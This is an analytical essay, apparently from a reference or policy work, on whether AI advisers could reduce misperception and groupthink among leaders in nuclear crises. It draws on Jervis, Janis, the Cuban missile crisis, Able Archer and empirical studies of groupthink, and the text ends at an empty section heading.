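# Would AI advisers reduce misperception and groupthink in nuclear crises?

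## The claim and the crises it concerns

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation in which at least one side has nuclear weapons and leaders think that someone may use them. It can last minutes or weeks. Political scientists have long argued that leaders in such crises are prone to misperception, meaning mistaken beliefs about another state's intentions, capabilities or view of their own state. They have also argued that the small groups around leaders unite behind a favoured option when they ought to be debating it. The psychologist Irving Janis called this groupthink, by which he meant a close group's drive to agree, strong enough to override a realistic appraisal of the alternatives.

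Since capable language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to prompts) appeared, some scholars and officials have proposed using AI to reduce both misperception and groupthink. They argue that a system that can draw on everything the adversary has published, and that has no place in the advisers' hierarchy, might show a president how the crisis looks from Moscow or Beijing and which evidence the advisers have overlooked. Critics reply that such a system repeats the assumptions of the people and texts that supply its information, gives no usable account of its reasoning, and makes weak judgements seem more authoritative than they are.

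### What counts as an AI adviser

An AI adviser is an AI system that informs or advises leaders or their staff but does not decide or launch anything. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, make a similar distinction for all decisions to go to war. They separate automated self-defence, in which a machine works out a response and carries it out, from decision support, in which a machine supplies predictions or recommendations and people make the final decision. They see three ways AI could matter for nuclear weapons: leaders could give it discretion over the decision, they could use it as an input to their own decision, or it could shift the nuclear balance (by making submarines easier to find, say) and so change what leaders fear. The claim about misperception and groupthink concerns only AI as an input to a human decision.

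Early warning is a separate job from advising. Satellites and radars look for launches, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the American system as semi-automated, with human operators who interpret the data. An AI tool for early warning deals with physical questions, such as whether an infrared signature is a missile or a sensor fault, while an adviser deals with questions about people, such as why the other side has moved its forces and how it will interpret an air strike. The two jobs overlap because, as Agahi points out, deciding whether a detected launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that a detection system may lack.

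Launch authority belongs to people, and in the United States the president alone can order nuclear use. The definition also excludes predictive maintenance of weapons, a use that appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025).

### How advice reaches a leader

Leaders see little raw intelligence. Agencies collect it, analysts write assessments, staff officers turn the assessments into options, and a small group of senior officials (in Washington, the National Security Council) argues over the options in front of the president. According to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, military headquarters have staffs because no commander can absorb all the data that a decision needs. Each staff section keeps part of that data in a "running estimate" and uses it to brief the commander.

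An AI adviser can work low in this chain, drafting the assessments and options that go up to the president, who may never learn that a machine wrote the first version. It can also take part in the crisis meeting itself. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) opens with a National Security Council meeting in which an AI system virtually occupies one seat. The Pentagon's tools so far work low in the chain, but the argument about groupthink mostly concerns an AI in the meeting.

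A leader may also have more than one AI adviser. Erskine and Miller note that the United States has 18 intelligence organizations, many of them on poor terms with one another, and expect different agencies to build their own systems. The leader could then face competing AI assessments, or a blend that keeps only what they all share. Competing assessments are not obviously bad if the concern is groupthink.

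### Days and minutes

A long crisis, such as the Cuban missile crisis, leaves time to question an AI adviser, doubt its answer and ask again. On 16 October 1962 aides showed John F. Kennedy photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He kept the discovery secret for six days while a group of advisers, the ExComm, argued over an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. He announced the blockade on 22 October, and on 28 October Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

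A launch warning leaves hardly any time to decide. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, a missile from a submarine close to the coast takes less, and detection, checking and the call to the president use up part of that. In the minutes that remain, the pressing question is whether the warning is real, which is a matter for early warning. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) raises the hope that AI in warning and surveillance could lengthen the time for decision, which might greatly reduce the risk of unintended escalation. This is a reasonable argument for AI, but it is about gaining time and has little to do with the quality of advice.

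Some crises are harder to classify. Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, ran for days, and some Soviet officials may have thought it was cover for an attack. Western leaders did not know they might be in a crisis, so an AI adviser would have had to flag Soviet fears without being asked. Long crises may also get shorter. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, warned in August 2026 that adversaries could use AI in cyberattacks and targeting in ways that shorten the time for decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*.

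### What is in use by late 2026

AI has spread quickly through American defence staffs. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, puts GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for language models, at 1.5 million users. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that analyse operational data and recommend courses of action; MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners, and not Strategic Command. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reports that the system turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds, while people keep the targeting decisions. (Anyone searching for official documents should know that a presidential order of September 2026 has federal agencies write "super intelligence" in place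 of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* explains.)

War on the Rocks reports that in a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI system built courses of action in under a minute, with a viability rating of 97 percent, while human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 percent. The vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The rating measured whether a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and available forces, not how an adversary would interpret it.

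Some products come closer to that. Erskine and Miller cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have tested systems meant to anticipate attacks. They also mention Defense Llama, a military version of Meta's language model that Scale AI developed and promotes for tasks including "understanding adversary vulnerabilities".

The public record on AI in nuclear command is thin, but as far as it shows, no nuclear-armed state has announced an AI adviser to its leader for nuclear crises. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls AI's national security role across the nuclear-armed states "still-nascent". Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, telling the Senate in 2025 that the command would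 use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats, and that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was writing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks. Both projects are for early warning.

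In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't cover the warning, intelligence, drafting of options and advice that come before a decision. A president who followed an AI adviser's recommendation exactly would still comply, provided he gave the order himself.

Other texts also cover the steps before a launch decision. Erskine and Miller quote the Pentagon's 2024 nuclear planning guidance, which promises a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. At a summit on military AI in Seoul that September, 61 states backed similar wording in a non-binding document. "Informing" plausibly covers an AI adviser. But a person can be involved without understanding what the machine has supplied, and Erskine and Miller fear that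 leaders could stay formally in the loop while merely endorsing outputs they cannot audit. Two years after the Biden-Xi meeting, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still started from the view that human launch authority is a broad political principle that needs operational safeguards.

### Who makes the claim

The advocates agree that people must keep the decision. They want rather different things from the machine.

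The international relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argued in 2024 that AI could help leaders empathize with an adversary. According to their summary in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a submission to the UN Secretary-General, AI could make a leader more open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and that the leader's own moves helped cause that fear. They do not claim that AI has empathy itself, and they want it to complement human judgement. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, which presents their paper, notes that AI cannot experience fear or trust.

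Chivvis and Kavanagh, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, propose a system that would challenge leaders' assumptions, attack the preferred strategy and check that nobody had overlooked a major alternative. Karina Vold of the University of Toronto, whose case Erskine and Miller summarize, would use AI to support commanders' judgement by limiting and ranking the possible courses of action, helping commanders picture how events might run, and offsetting their fatigue. The two proposals conflict because shortening the list of options saves time while lengthening it guards against groupthink, and a tool can hardly do both at once.

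Another disagreement is about prediction. Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants models of Chinese decision-making and of individual Chinese leaders that estimate the odds of Beijing's possible reactions. In his invented example, an American conventional strike destroys a naval base on Hainan, and the model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among others. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for a network run by the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay calls prediction the wrong benchmark. He wants to run simulated crises hundreds of times to map how they escalate or settle.

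This affects what could count as evidence. Odds can in principle prove inaccurate, but there has been no war between nuclear powers on this scale to check them against, so nobody could say whether the combined 12% for a nuclear reply in Peters's example was about right. A map of possible paths cannot be wrong in the same way, which makes Keay's claim safer but also makes it hard to say what would count as failure.

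### The Carnegie workshop

Chivvis and Kavanagh tried out the idea with a group of technology and regional experts, using a hypothetical crisis in which China blockades Taiwan. They looked at the speed of decisions, perception and misperception, groupthink, and rivalry between government departments. As the crisis unfolded, they offered the experts an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. They also had the experts consider hypothetical intelligence that China had taken humans out of its own decision loop, and a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest by Chinese security forces.

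The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system behind the assistant and to weigh its recommendations against those of the human specialists in the room, rather than defer to it. The AI became "just another voice in the process". All this took time, and the workshop suggested several ways in which AI could slow commanders down, although Pentagon officials had promoted it as a way to speed them up. The delay may be useful in a crisis that lasts days, but a launch warning would leave no time for the experts' questions.

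The findings on groupthink were mixed. A well-designed system, properly used, could widen the range of options and reduce the bias toward whichever option came up first or most recently. But if the people in the room thought the system was all-knowing, they could converge on its view, and one expert compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh were more pessimistic about misperception. They concluded that the spread of AI could make some of its causes worse, partly because leaders would not know whether a person or a machine was behind the adversary's moves. They expected the department that owned the system to gain influence, and they thought that leaders' training and prior experience with the system could decide whether it helped or harmed.

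The assistant was imaginary, so the workshop could not test whether its advice would have been any good. The article gives no number of participants and reports no comparison with a group that faced the same blockade without an assistant. The evidence on groupthink is also mixed. The experts feared that other officials would defer to the assistant, but this was only what they imagined, and they themselves cross-examined it. They were specialists in an exercise, though, and officials with a president waiting for an answer might not do the same.

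### Six premises

Six things have to be true for an AI adviser to reduce misperception and groupthink, compared with the same leaders relying on their ordinary staff.

1. Misperception and conformity do much of the damage in crises. If states reach the brink mainly because their interests clash, a better view of the adversary will not bring them back.
2. A model can represent the adversary's view better than the leader's advisers do. Peters is open about needing this: his conclusion, that it would be irresponsible not to use such models, begins with an "if".
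3. The model's errors differ enough from the staff's to expose what the staff missed. A system that goes wrong wherever the staff goes wrong adds confidence and no information.
4. Leaders listen when it disagrees with them.
5. Leaders give it no more weight than it deserves.
6. Its use creates no new misperception between the two sides, for instance over how far the adversary relies on a machine.

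The premises affect one another. Whatever leads a president to heed a dissenting AI adviser, such as a strong reputation or a place in crisis meetings, will tend to make him heed it when it is wrong. Knowing more about the adversary can also conflict with offering a different view from the staff's, because a model trained on the staff's own reports will have more information about the adversary but will also produce analysis more like the staff's.

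Not every advocate needs all six at full strength, either. Keay's map of escalation paths can be useful even if it doesn't outdo the best China specialist in the building, but Peters's odds are useful only if they do. The harm from failure also varies. Leaders who ignore the adviser waste some time and money, but if they trust it too much, or if it leads each side to misread the other, they are worse off than without it.

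## Misperception, mirror-imaging and wishful thinking

A leader who decides alone can misjudge an adversary as badly as a committee can, so misperception needs to be tested separately from groupthink. The political scientist Robert Jervis did much to define it. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he points out that leaders have to predict how other states will act, so they form an image of those states and their intentions. That image can be wrong, and leaders can also misread a particular action. Jervis expanded the argument in a 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. The 1968 article is about intentions, while Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, also counts mistakes about third states among the misperceptions that bear most directly on war.

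### Errors of expectation and errors of motive

Jervis's central hypothesis is that decision-makers fit new information into the theories they already hold. He cites an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman tested how quickly people recognized playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour for their suit. People were slower to recognize the miscoloured cards, and some at first mistook them for normal ones. Jervis considers the habit reasonable up to a point, because nobody can interpret facts without some theory, and a well-supported theory should survive a few conflicting reports. But he thinks leaders more often err by clinging to a theory than by dropping it too soon.

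Mirror-imaging, the assumption that the adversary sees and weighs things as one's own side does, is an error of expectation. Advisers know their own government's intentions well and the adversary's poorly, so they fill the gap with what they know about their own side. Jervis describes two forms of mirror-imaging. Leaders who aren't hiding their intentions tend to assume others perceive them correctly, and people who don't feel threatening find it hard to believe that anyone fears them.

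Wishful thinking occurs when a leader judges an outcome more likely because he wants or needs it. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued for its importance in *Between Peace and War* (1981), a study of international crises. In what he called brinkmanship, a state challenges an important commitment of its adversary and expects the adversary to back down. Lebow argued that leaders often did this under heavy domestic or strategic pressure and with little evidence that the adversary would yield, persuading themselves that the challenge would work because they needed it to.

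Jervis doubted that wishful thinking is as common as people suppose. American planners misjudged Cuban politics before the Bay of Pigs landing of April 1961, but their theory that Communist governments are unpopular would have led them to the same forecast even without wishful thinking. The cause of such errors matters for an AI adviser. Better evidence can correct a mistaken expectation, but people who need a belief have a reason to reject the evidence against it.

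Many wrong beliefs come from neither mirror-imaging nor wishful thinking. Jervis compares them to the mistakes of a one-eyed observer, to whom a nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can look identical. A wrong guess wouldn't mean that the observer's mind had distorted the picture. Jervis finds that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, and Neville Chamberlain, who was wrong, both fitted each German move into a view they already had. So a failed forecast doesn't prove bad reasoning. To prove that, a critic has to show that the forecasters should have drawn a different conclusion from the evidence they had at the time.

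### Reading an alert

Invented numbers can illustrate how mirror-imaging affects a judgement. Suppose advisers put the chance that the adversary is planning an attack at 5%, and then his nuclear forces go on alert. He would put them on alert 80% of the time if he were planning an attack, and perhaps 20% of the time if he were peaceful but afraid of being attacked. Advisers who cannot imagine that he is afraid would put the second figure lower, say at 5%, allowing only for drills and accidents.

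The table applies both figures to 2,000 imaginary crises, in 100 of which the adversary plans to attack.

| | Advisers think he can be frightened (20%) | Advisers think he cannot (5%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts when he plans an attack (100 crises) | 80 | 80 |
| Alerts when he is peaceful (1,900 crises) | 380 | 95 |
| Share of alerts that mean an attack | 80 of 460, about 17% | 80 of 175, about 46% |

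In both columns the adversary has done the same thing and the advisers started with the same suspicion of him. They differ only over whether a peaceful government could be afraid of theirs. The alert is evidence of an attack only to the extent that an attacker is more likely than a peaceful government to go on alert. An attacker is four times as likely to do so if a peaceful government could be afraid, and sixteen times as likely if it could not. Jervis makes the same point without numbers when he warns that evidence consistent with one's theory may be just as consistent with another. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading toward Norway and took this as confirmation that the Germans meant to break out into the Atlantic. The ships were on their way to invade Norway, and the early part of the course was the same for either plan.

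The difference between a 17% and a 46% chance of attack can change a decision. Suppose a president must choose between raising his own alert and waiting. Waiting could leave his forces unready if an attack comes, and raising the alert could frighten the adversary further if no attack was planned. At 17%, raising the alert makes sense only if being caught unready would be at least about 4.9 times as bad as a needless alarm. At 46%, it makes sense if being caught unready would be at least about 1.2 times as bad.

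Of these figures, an adviser could best correct the one for the frightened but peaceful adversary. The 80% is a guess, because nobody has a record of how nuclear powers behave just before attacking one another, but an error in it would change the answer fairly little: at 60% the answer falls to about 14%, and at 100% it rises to only about 21%. The initial 5% matters more (doubling it gives about 31%), but it sums up everything the advisers believe about the adversary, and no single fact settles it. Peaceful alerts, however, have happened many times, so an adviser, human or machine, could list the adversary's past alerts, note what his opponents were doing at the time and point out that none led to an attack.

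The example sorts adversaries into those who plan an attack and those who are peaceful, but an adversary with no plan to attack may still strike first out of fear. No adviser can fix this with better numbers. A president who concludes that the alert probably reflects fear may still be in danger, and his next move may decide whether the adversary strikes.

### The September 1962 estimate

On 19 September 1962 American intelligence agencies gave policymakers a formal assessment of Soviet arms shipments to Cuba, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). Analysts wrote that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was arming Fidel Castro to deter an American attempt to overthrow him. They saw a military advantage for the Soviets in installing medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles there, but judged it unlikely because it would not fit Soviet practice or policy as they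 understood it. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba.

The CIA's own later publication *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* ranks this among the greatest blunders of its kind in American intelligence. Kent, who headed the board that produced the estimate, disagreed. His *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) argues that his analysts weighed the evidence fairly and that hardly any of it pointed to missiles. The CIA's inspector general later searched more than a thousand reports from observers on the ground and found eight that might have related to offensive weapons. Kent thought two or three of these should have made analysts stop and think, but none had arrived by 19 September, when the estimate was issued. *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Keeley, 2022) dates the first credible human report of possible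 missiles to 21 September. The Soviets had worked hard to prevent leaks. According to Heitchue (2022), the few officials in charge carried all the plans by hand, sent nothing even in code, and named the operation after a town near the Bering Sea so that their own colleagues would think it was an Arctic exercise.

With no direct evidence, the analysts reasoned from intent. The Soviet leadership had been cautious throughout the Cold War, and Americans were furious about a Communist government in Cuba. The analysts assumed that the Soviets knew this and so would not take the risk. That assumption is the weak step, because it credits Khrushchev with the Americans' own view of the American mood. Kent lists "he is well informed" among the assumptions behind such forecasts, and he concedes that the analysts missed the decision because they couldn't believe that Khrushchev would make a mistake. This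 comes close to mirror-imaging. But the Soviet record did show caution, so Kent can fairly call the estimate a reasonable inference that turned out wrong, as even well-made estimates sometimes do.

Some critics told Kent that his staff should have looked at the world through Soviet eyes. He found this insulting because he considered doing so the first rule of the trade. He describes an intelligence service that set up an imitation Kremlin staff, which included some former Communists. Its members soon produced flawless Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, which Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored. Kent thought his own experts did reason like the Soviet leadership but could not foresee that an eccentric view would briefly win inside it.

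If Kent is right, an AI adviser that learned about Khrushchev from past Soviet behavior would probably have repeated the estimate, because that behavior had been cautious. Kent himself expected little from machines. He wrote that analysts were stuck with the methods of science unless they gave them up for "the 'programmer' and his computer" or went back to the medicine man.

Kent's defence is weakened by the fact that John McCone, the head of the CIA, looked at the same shipments and suspected that missiles were coming. McCone reasoned that the Soviets would not put expensive anti-aircraft missiles all over Cuba unless they had something there to hide from American aircraft. Kent could describe mental traps very well, and Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, concludes from his essay that being aware of such traps isn't enough to avoid them.

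### Khrushchev's gamble

Khrushchev made the more serious mistake. He planned to install the missiles in secret and reveal them in November, after the American congressional elections. He thought Kennedy would protest but then accept them because they would already be in place.

Kent guesses that Khrushchev concluded American resolve was weakening after watching Kennedy accept the failure at the Bay of Pigs, the Berlin Wall and setbacks in Laos. Kent also suspects that the attraction of the large strategic gain the missiles promised "wishfully nudged" the estimate of the risk. He adds that the Soviets may never have worked out how much backing down in public would hurt them. This is close to Lebow's account of brinkmanship.

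Jervis's objection applies here too. A string of American retreats is evidence, and a leader with no wishes in the matter might have drawn the same conclusion from it. Khrushchev may also have been mirror-imaging. Moscow had put up with American nuclear missiles in Turkey, on the Soviet border, so he could think that Washington would put up with Soviet missiles in Cuba. The best sign of his motive is what he did when the evidence changed. Kennedy warned publicly on 4 and 13 September that he would not tolerate offensive missiles in Cuba, and Khrushchev went ahead. But by then ships were already carrying the weapons across the Atlantic, and he may have carried on without believing that all would be well. The case suggests wishful thinking but doesn't prove it.

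Kent points out that Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, could have learned how Americans felt about Cuba from newspapers, radio, television and the *Congressional Record*. Language models learn from this kind of public text, and with access to it in 1962, Khrushchev could have used one to predict that Kennedy was unlikely to give way. Kent suspected, however, that Moscow paid little attention to anything its spies had not stolen. Moscow had kept the missiles secret from Dobrynin as well as from the Americans, so the person best placed to correct the Soviet error couldn't have warned against them. An AI adviser couldn't have warned against them either unless Khrushchev told it what he was planning.

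### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with Moscow were at their worst for about twenty years, and the exercise had new features, including messages that moved imaginary forces step by step to general alert. Parts of the Soviet military reacted in ways they had not during earlier exercises. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, drew on more than 75 interviews. It reported that the Soviets moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them, suspended nearly all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, and flew more than 36 intelligence flights, far more than in earlier years.

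Billy Minter, the commander of the US Air Forces in Europe, then faced something like the choice in the worked example. His intelligence chief in Germany, Leonard Perroots, told him about the unusual activity. According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), Minter was about to respond in the usual way when Perroots advised him to wait, because the Soviets were probably reacting to the exercise. The board also thinks that waiting was right but gives Perroots less credit. It says he made the recommendation "in ignorance", since nobody had told him that Soviet thinking about an American attack might have changed.

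Analysts in Washington may have been mistaken when they wrote, in two estimates of May and August 1984, that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict and that the talk of war was propaganda. The board objected mainly to their certainty, because they had acknowledged in the May estimate that they knew too little about the leaders' state of mind. It also found mirror-imaging. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, struggled to believe that the Soviets could fear an American nuclear strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous.

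In the worked example, advisers who cannot imagine that the other side is afraid become more worried about an attack. In 1984 the same failure made analysts less worried, because they had a third explanation, that the Soviets were bluffing. So mirror-imaging doesn't always make a government more alarmed. It leads advisers to rule out one explanation and give more weight to whichever others they have in mind.

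How frightened the Soviets were is still in dispute. The board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried them but found it hard to gauge how much, partly because American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilization. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), which uses archives of former Warsaw Pact countries, finds that the Pact's observers followed the exercise without alarm. It also finds that Project RYaN, the Soviet effort to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, which included a computer model, was nowhere near operational. In 2009, the historian Vojtech Mastny had expressed similar doubts about the war scare.

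Both accounts may be partly right. Air force commanders can load weapons as a precaution while political leaders stay calm, and the board's evidence is strongest on what military units did. Its case that Soviet leaders were afraid rests more on speeches, defectors such as the KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky, and inference from timing. The archives could still be missing the discussions that mattered, since very few people in Moscow could have ordered a nuclear strike. But Miles's findings make it unsafe to treat Able Archer as a case where someone narrowly prevented a war, as advocates of better perspective-taking are tempted to do.

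The criticism of the 1984 estimates holds whichever side of this argument is right. The board wanted analysts to write out each major explanation in full: that the Soviets were running a propaganda campaign, that Kremlin factions were exaggerating the threat for their own purposes, or that the leaders truly feared a first strike. Analysts should then have rated each explanation on how likely it was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. Even if genuine fear had been rated least likely, it might still have deserved the most attention, because wrongly dismissing it would have been the most dangerous mistake.

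### What could have corrected these errors

More information was enough to correct the September estimate, and the photographs of 14 October did so at once. A different point of view would have helped mainly in deciding where to look. Jervis notes that some ships bound for Cuba had unusually large hatches and rode high in the water, a sign of bulky but light cargo that was probably missiles. He thinks that only someone who had set out to show that the Soviets would take great risks was likely to notice. An AI adviser assigned to make that case could have gone through thousands of shipping and refugee reports without getting tired, which is probably the best use for one in the whole episode. It would also have raised false alarms. Kent recalled that there were reports to support almost any theory, and that aerial photographs had repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong.

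In 1984 a different point of view would have done more good than extra information. William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent Reagan a memorandum in June listing signs that the Soviets might be truly worried, yet two months later the analysts repeated their conclusion almost word for word. One explanation, from Jervis, is that people can dismiss contrary reports one by one when they would have to reconsider if the reports came all together. Software that keeps such reports together and compares them with each explanation could help with that. But Reagan asked the right question without it. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, records that he asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were only "huffing and puffing". He needed analysts who would treat the question as open. If Miles is right that Moscow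 was calm, an adviser that presented Soviet fear as certain would have replaced one overconfident answer with another.

Neither remedy would probably have stopped Khrushchev. American newspapers had published the information, and he could have learned the American point of view by asking his own ambassador. He had arranged matters so that few people could object, and he had strong reasons not to want objections. The Cuban crisis is the best support for the first premise, because Khrushchev probably would not have sent the missiles if he had read Kennedy correctly. But the most damaging misperception was in Moscow, where no adviser to an American president could have corrected it.

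## Groupthink and the evidence for it

Khrushchev decided largely alone to put missiles in Cuba and kept the plan from people who might have objected. Groupthink theory, by contrast, is about leaders who consult advisers, but whose advisers agree too easily. An AI adviser that disagrees would help such leaders only if easy agreement often leads to bad decisions. Psychologists and political scientists have spent fifty years trying to find out whether it does.

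### Janis's causal chain

Janis, a Yale psychologist, had noticed in his studies of small groups of ordinary citizens that members often sought agreement when they felt strong solidarity, according to the Yale Alumni Magazine. He suspected that something similar had happened in the White House before the Bay of Pigs landing. In *Groupthink*, an early draft of the theory, he starts from Kennedy's question, "How could we have been so stupid?", and rejects stupidity as the answer because the advisers were some of the most capable people in the history of American government.

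He set out the theory in a book in 1972 and revised it in 1982. As Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, lay it out, each step leads to the next:

1. Certain conditions make groupthink likely. The group must be at least moderately cohesive, which Janis thought necessary but not sufficient. Some of the other conditions concern organization: the group has little contact with outsiders, its leader has no tradition of impartiality, it lacks methodical procedures, and its members have similar backgrounds and ideologies. The rest concern stress, which comes from an outside threat with little hope of a better solution than the leader's, and from low self-esteem after a recent failure, a very difficult task or a moral dilemma.
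2. Members begin to seek agreement above all.
3. Eight symptoms appear. Members feel invulnerable, believe in the group's morality, explain away warnings and stereotype opponents. They also censor themselves, press dissenters to conform, believe that everyone agrees, and act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group.
4. The decision process suffers from seven defects. The group considers too few alternatives and objectives, does not re-examine the option it prefers or those it has rejected, searches poorly for information, interprets what it finds selectively, and makes no contingency plans.
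5. The decision is less likely to succeed.

Janis thought that stress drove groupthink. People tend to avoid thinking about painful choices, and he saw groupthink as a collective form of this avoidance. If he was right, groupthink should be common in nuclear crises, because a few officials who know each other well meet in secret under extreme threat.

### One president, two decisions

Janis's best-known evidence is a comparison of two decisions President Kennedy made with many of the same advisers: the Bay of Pigs invasion and, eighteen months later, the response to the Cuban missile crisis. Before the Bay of Pigs, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide, had serious doubts about the plan but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told him to stop pressing his objections because the president had made up his mind. During the missile crisis,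 the president stayed away from some meetings of the ExComm, his group of advisers, and its members split into subgroups that criticized one another's plans. Janis took the ExComm as his model of a vigilant group.

The psychologist Clark McCauley, who reanalysed Janis's cases in 1989, thought the missile crisis involved two decisions. According to Esser's *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998), McCauley argued that the ExComm first agreed quickly that the United States had to make a tough military response, and only then debated carefully what form it should take. He classed the first decision as groupthink and the second as vigilant.

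If McCauley is right, an AI adviser that joined the ExComm on its second or third day would have found a healthy debate about which military option to choose but none about whether to use force. To widen the choice, it would have had to raise that question in the first few hours, when officials were still taking in the photographs.

### Tests on historical decisions

The most ambitious test of the theory is a 1992 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues. According to Esser, they compared ten cases, seven that Janis had analysed and three he had suggested as likely examples. They used a Q-sort, in which raters sort a set of descriptive statements by how well each one fits. The raters sorted the statements to describe each group as the writer of a book or article about the case would have. Tetlock's team then compared each resulting profile with profiles of an ideal groupthink group, an ideal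 vigilant group and several other types.

The profiles matched Janis's verdict on all seven of his cases. Of the other three, the British cabinet that appeased Hitler fit the groupthink pattern, but Gerald Ford's operation to free the crew of the *Mayaguez* in 1975 and Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran in 1980 did not. The team then used a statistical method to estimate the strength of each link in the proposed causal chain. Faults in organization and procedure were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, agreement-seeking to the symptoms, and the symptoms to defective decisions. The links from cohesion and a stressful situation were weak.

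The strong links may partly reflect how similar the concepts are, since a group whose members censor themselves and press dissenters to conform is almost by definition seeking agreement. The people who wrote the books also knew how each decision had turned out, and Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know a result was bad infer that the process was bad too. The Iran rescue is partial evidence against such a bias here. It failed disastrously, yet the accounts still described a group that had deliberated well, so the raters weren't simply labelling every failure as groupthink.

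McCauley's counts are less favourable to Janis. Two of his eight conditions, a cohesive group and an outside threat, were present in all eight decisions, so only the other six could separate good decisions from bad ones. Aldag and Fuller report that the six groupthink decisions had 21 of a possible 36 instances of these conditions (58%), against 5 of 12 in the two vigilant decisions (42%). The gap depends heavily on Watergate, the only case with all six conditions. Without it, the groupthink decisions had 15 of 30 (50%).

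McCauley's cases also show why a weak result for cohesion or stress is hard to interpret. If every group in a sample is close-knit and under threat, neither factor can explain why some decided better than others. The whole sample could still have decided worse than relaxed groups of strangers would have.

Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth (1987) scored American decision-making in 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 for the seven defects. They found that decisions with more defects had worse results for American interests and increased international conflict more. In *Antecedents of groupthink*, Schafer and Crichlow (1996) looked for the sources of the defects in the same crises. Two conditions from Janis's list, a leader with no tradition of impartiality and a lack of methodical procedures, were related to faulty decisions. Overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure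 toward uniformity were also related, but Janis had classed these as groups of symptoms, so they do little to explain how groupthink starts. Homogeneity and a recent failure had no relation to faulty decisions.

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They coded the decision processes themselves from case studies and had 21 foreign-policy experts rate the results, so different people judged process and outcome. Stress and time pressure had very little to do with the results or with how well groups handled information. Group structure and information handling were both significantly related to the results.

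Groups under stress did about as well as the others in these cases. For ordinary foreign-policy decisions, that gives little support to some advocates' hope that AI will help because machines don't get tired or frightened. But no president in the sample had to respond to a launch warning within minutes, and that kind of stress may have effects these cases could not show.

In *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* (2010), Schafer and Crichlow studied 39 cases under nine administrations and concluded that the people a president appoints and the way he organizes his central decision-making bodies set an administration's course before any particular issue comes up. By this account, an AI adviser introduced during a crisis would arrive after that course was set. In *Explaining groupthink* (1999), Schafer compared several psychological traits of leaders and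 found that only conceptual complexity, roughly the ability to see several sides of an issue, was strongly linked to groupthink. The leaders who most need a dissenting adviser may therefore be the least interested in having one.

### Tests in the laboratory

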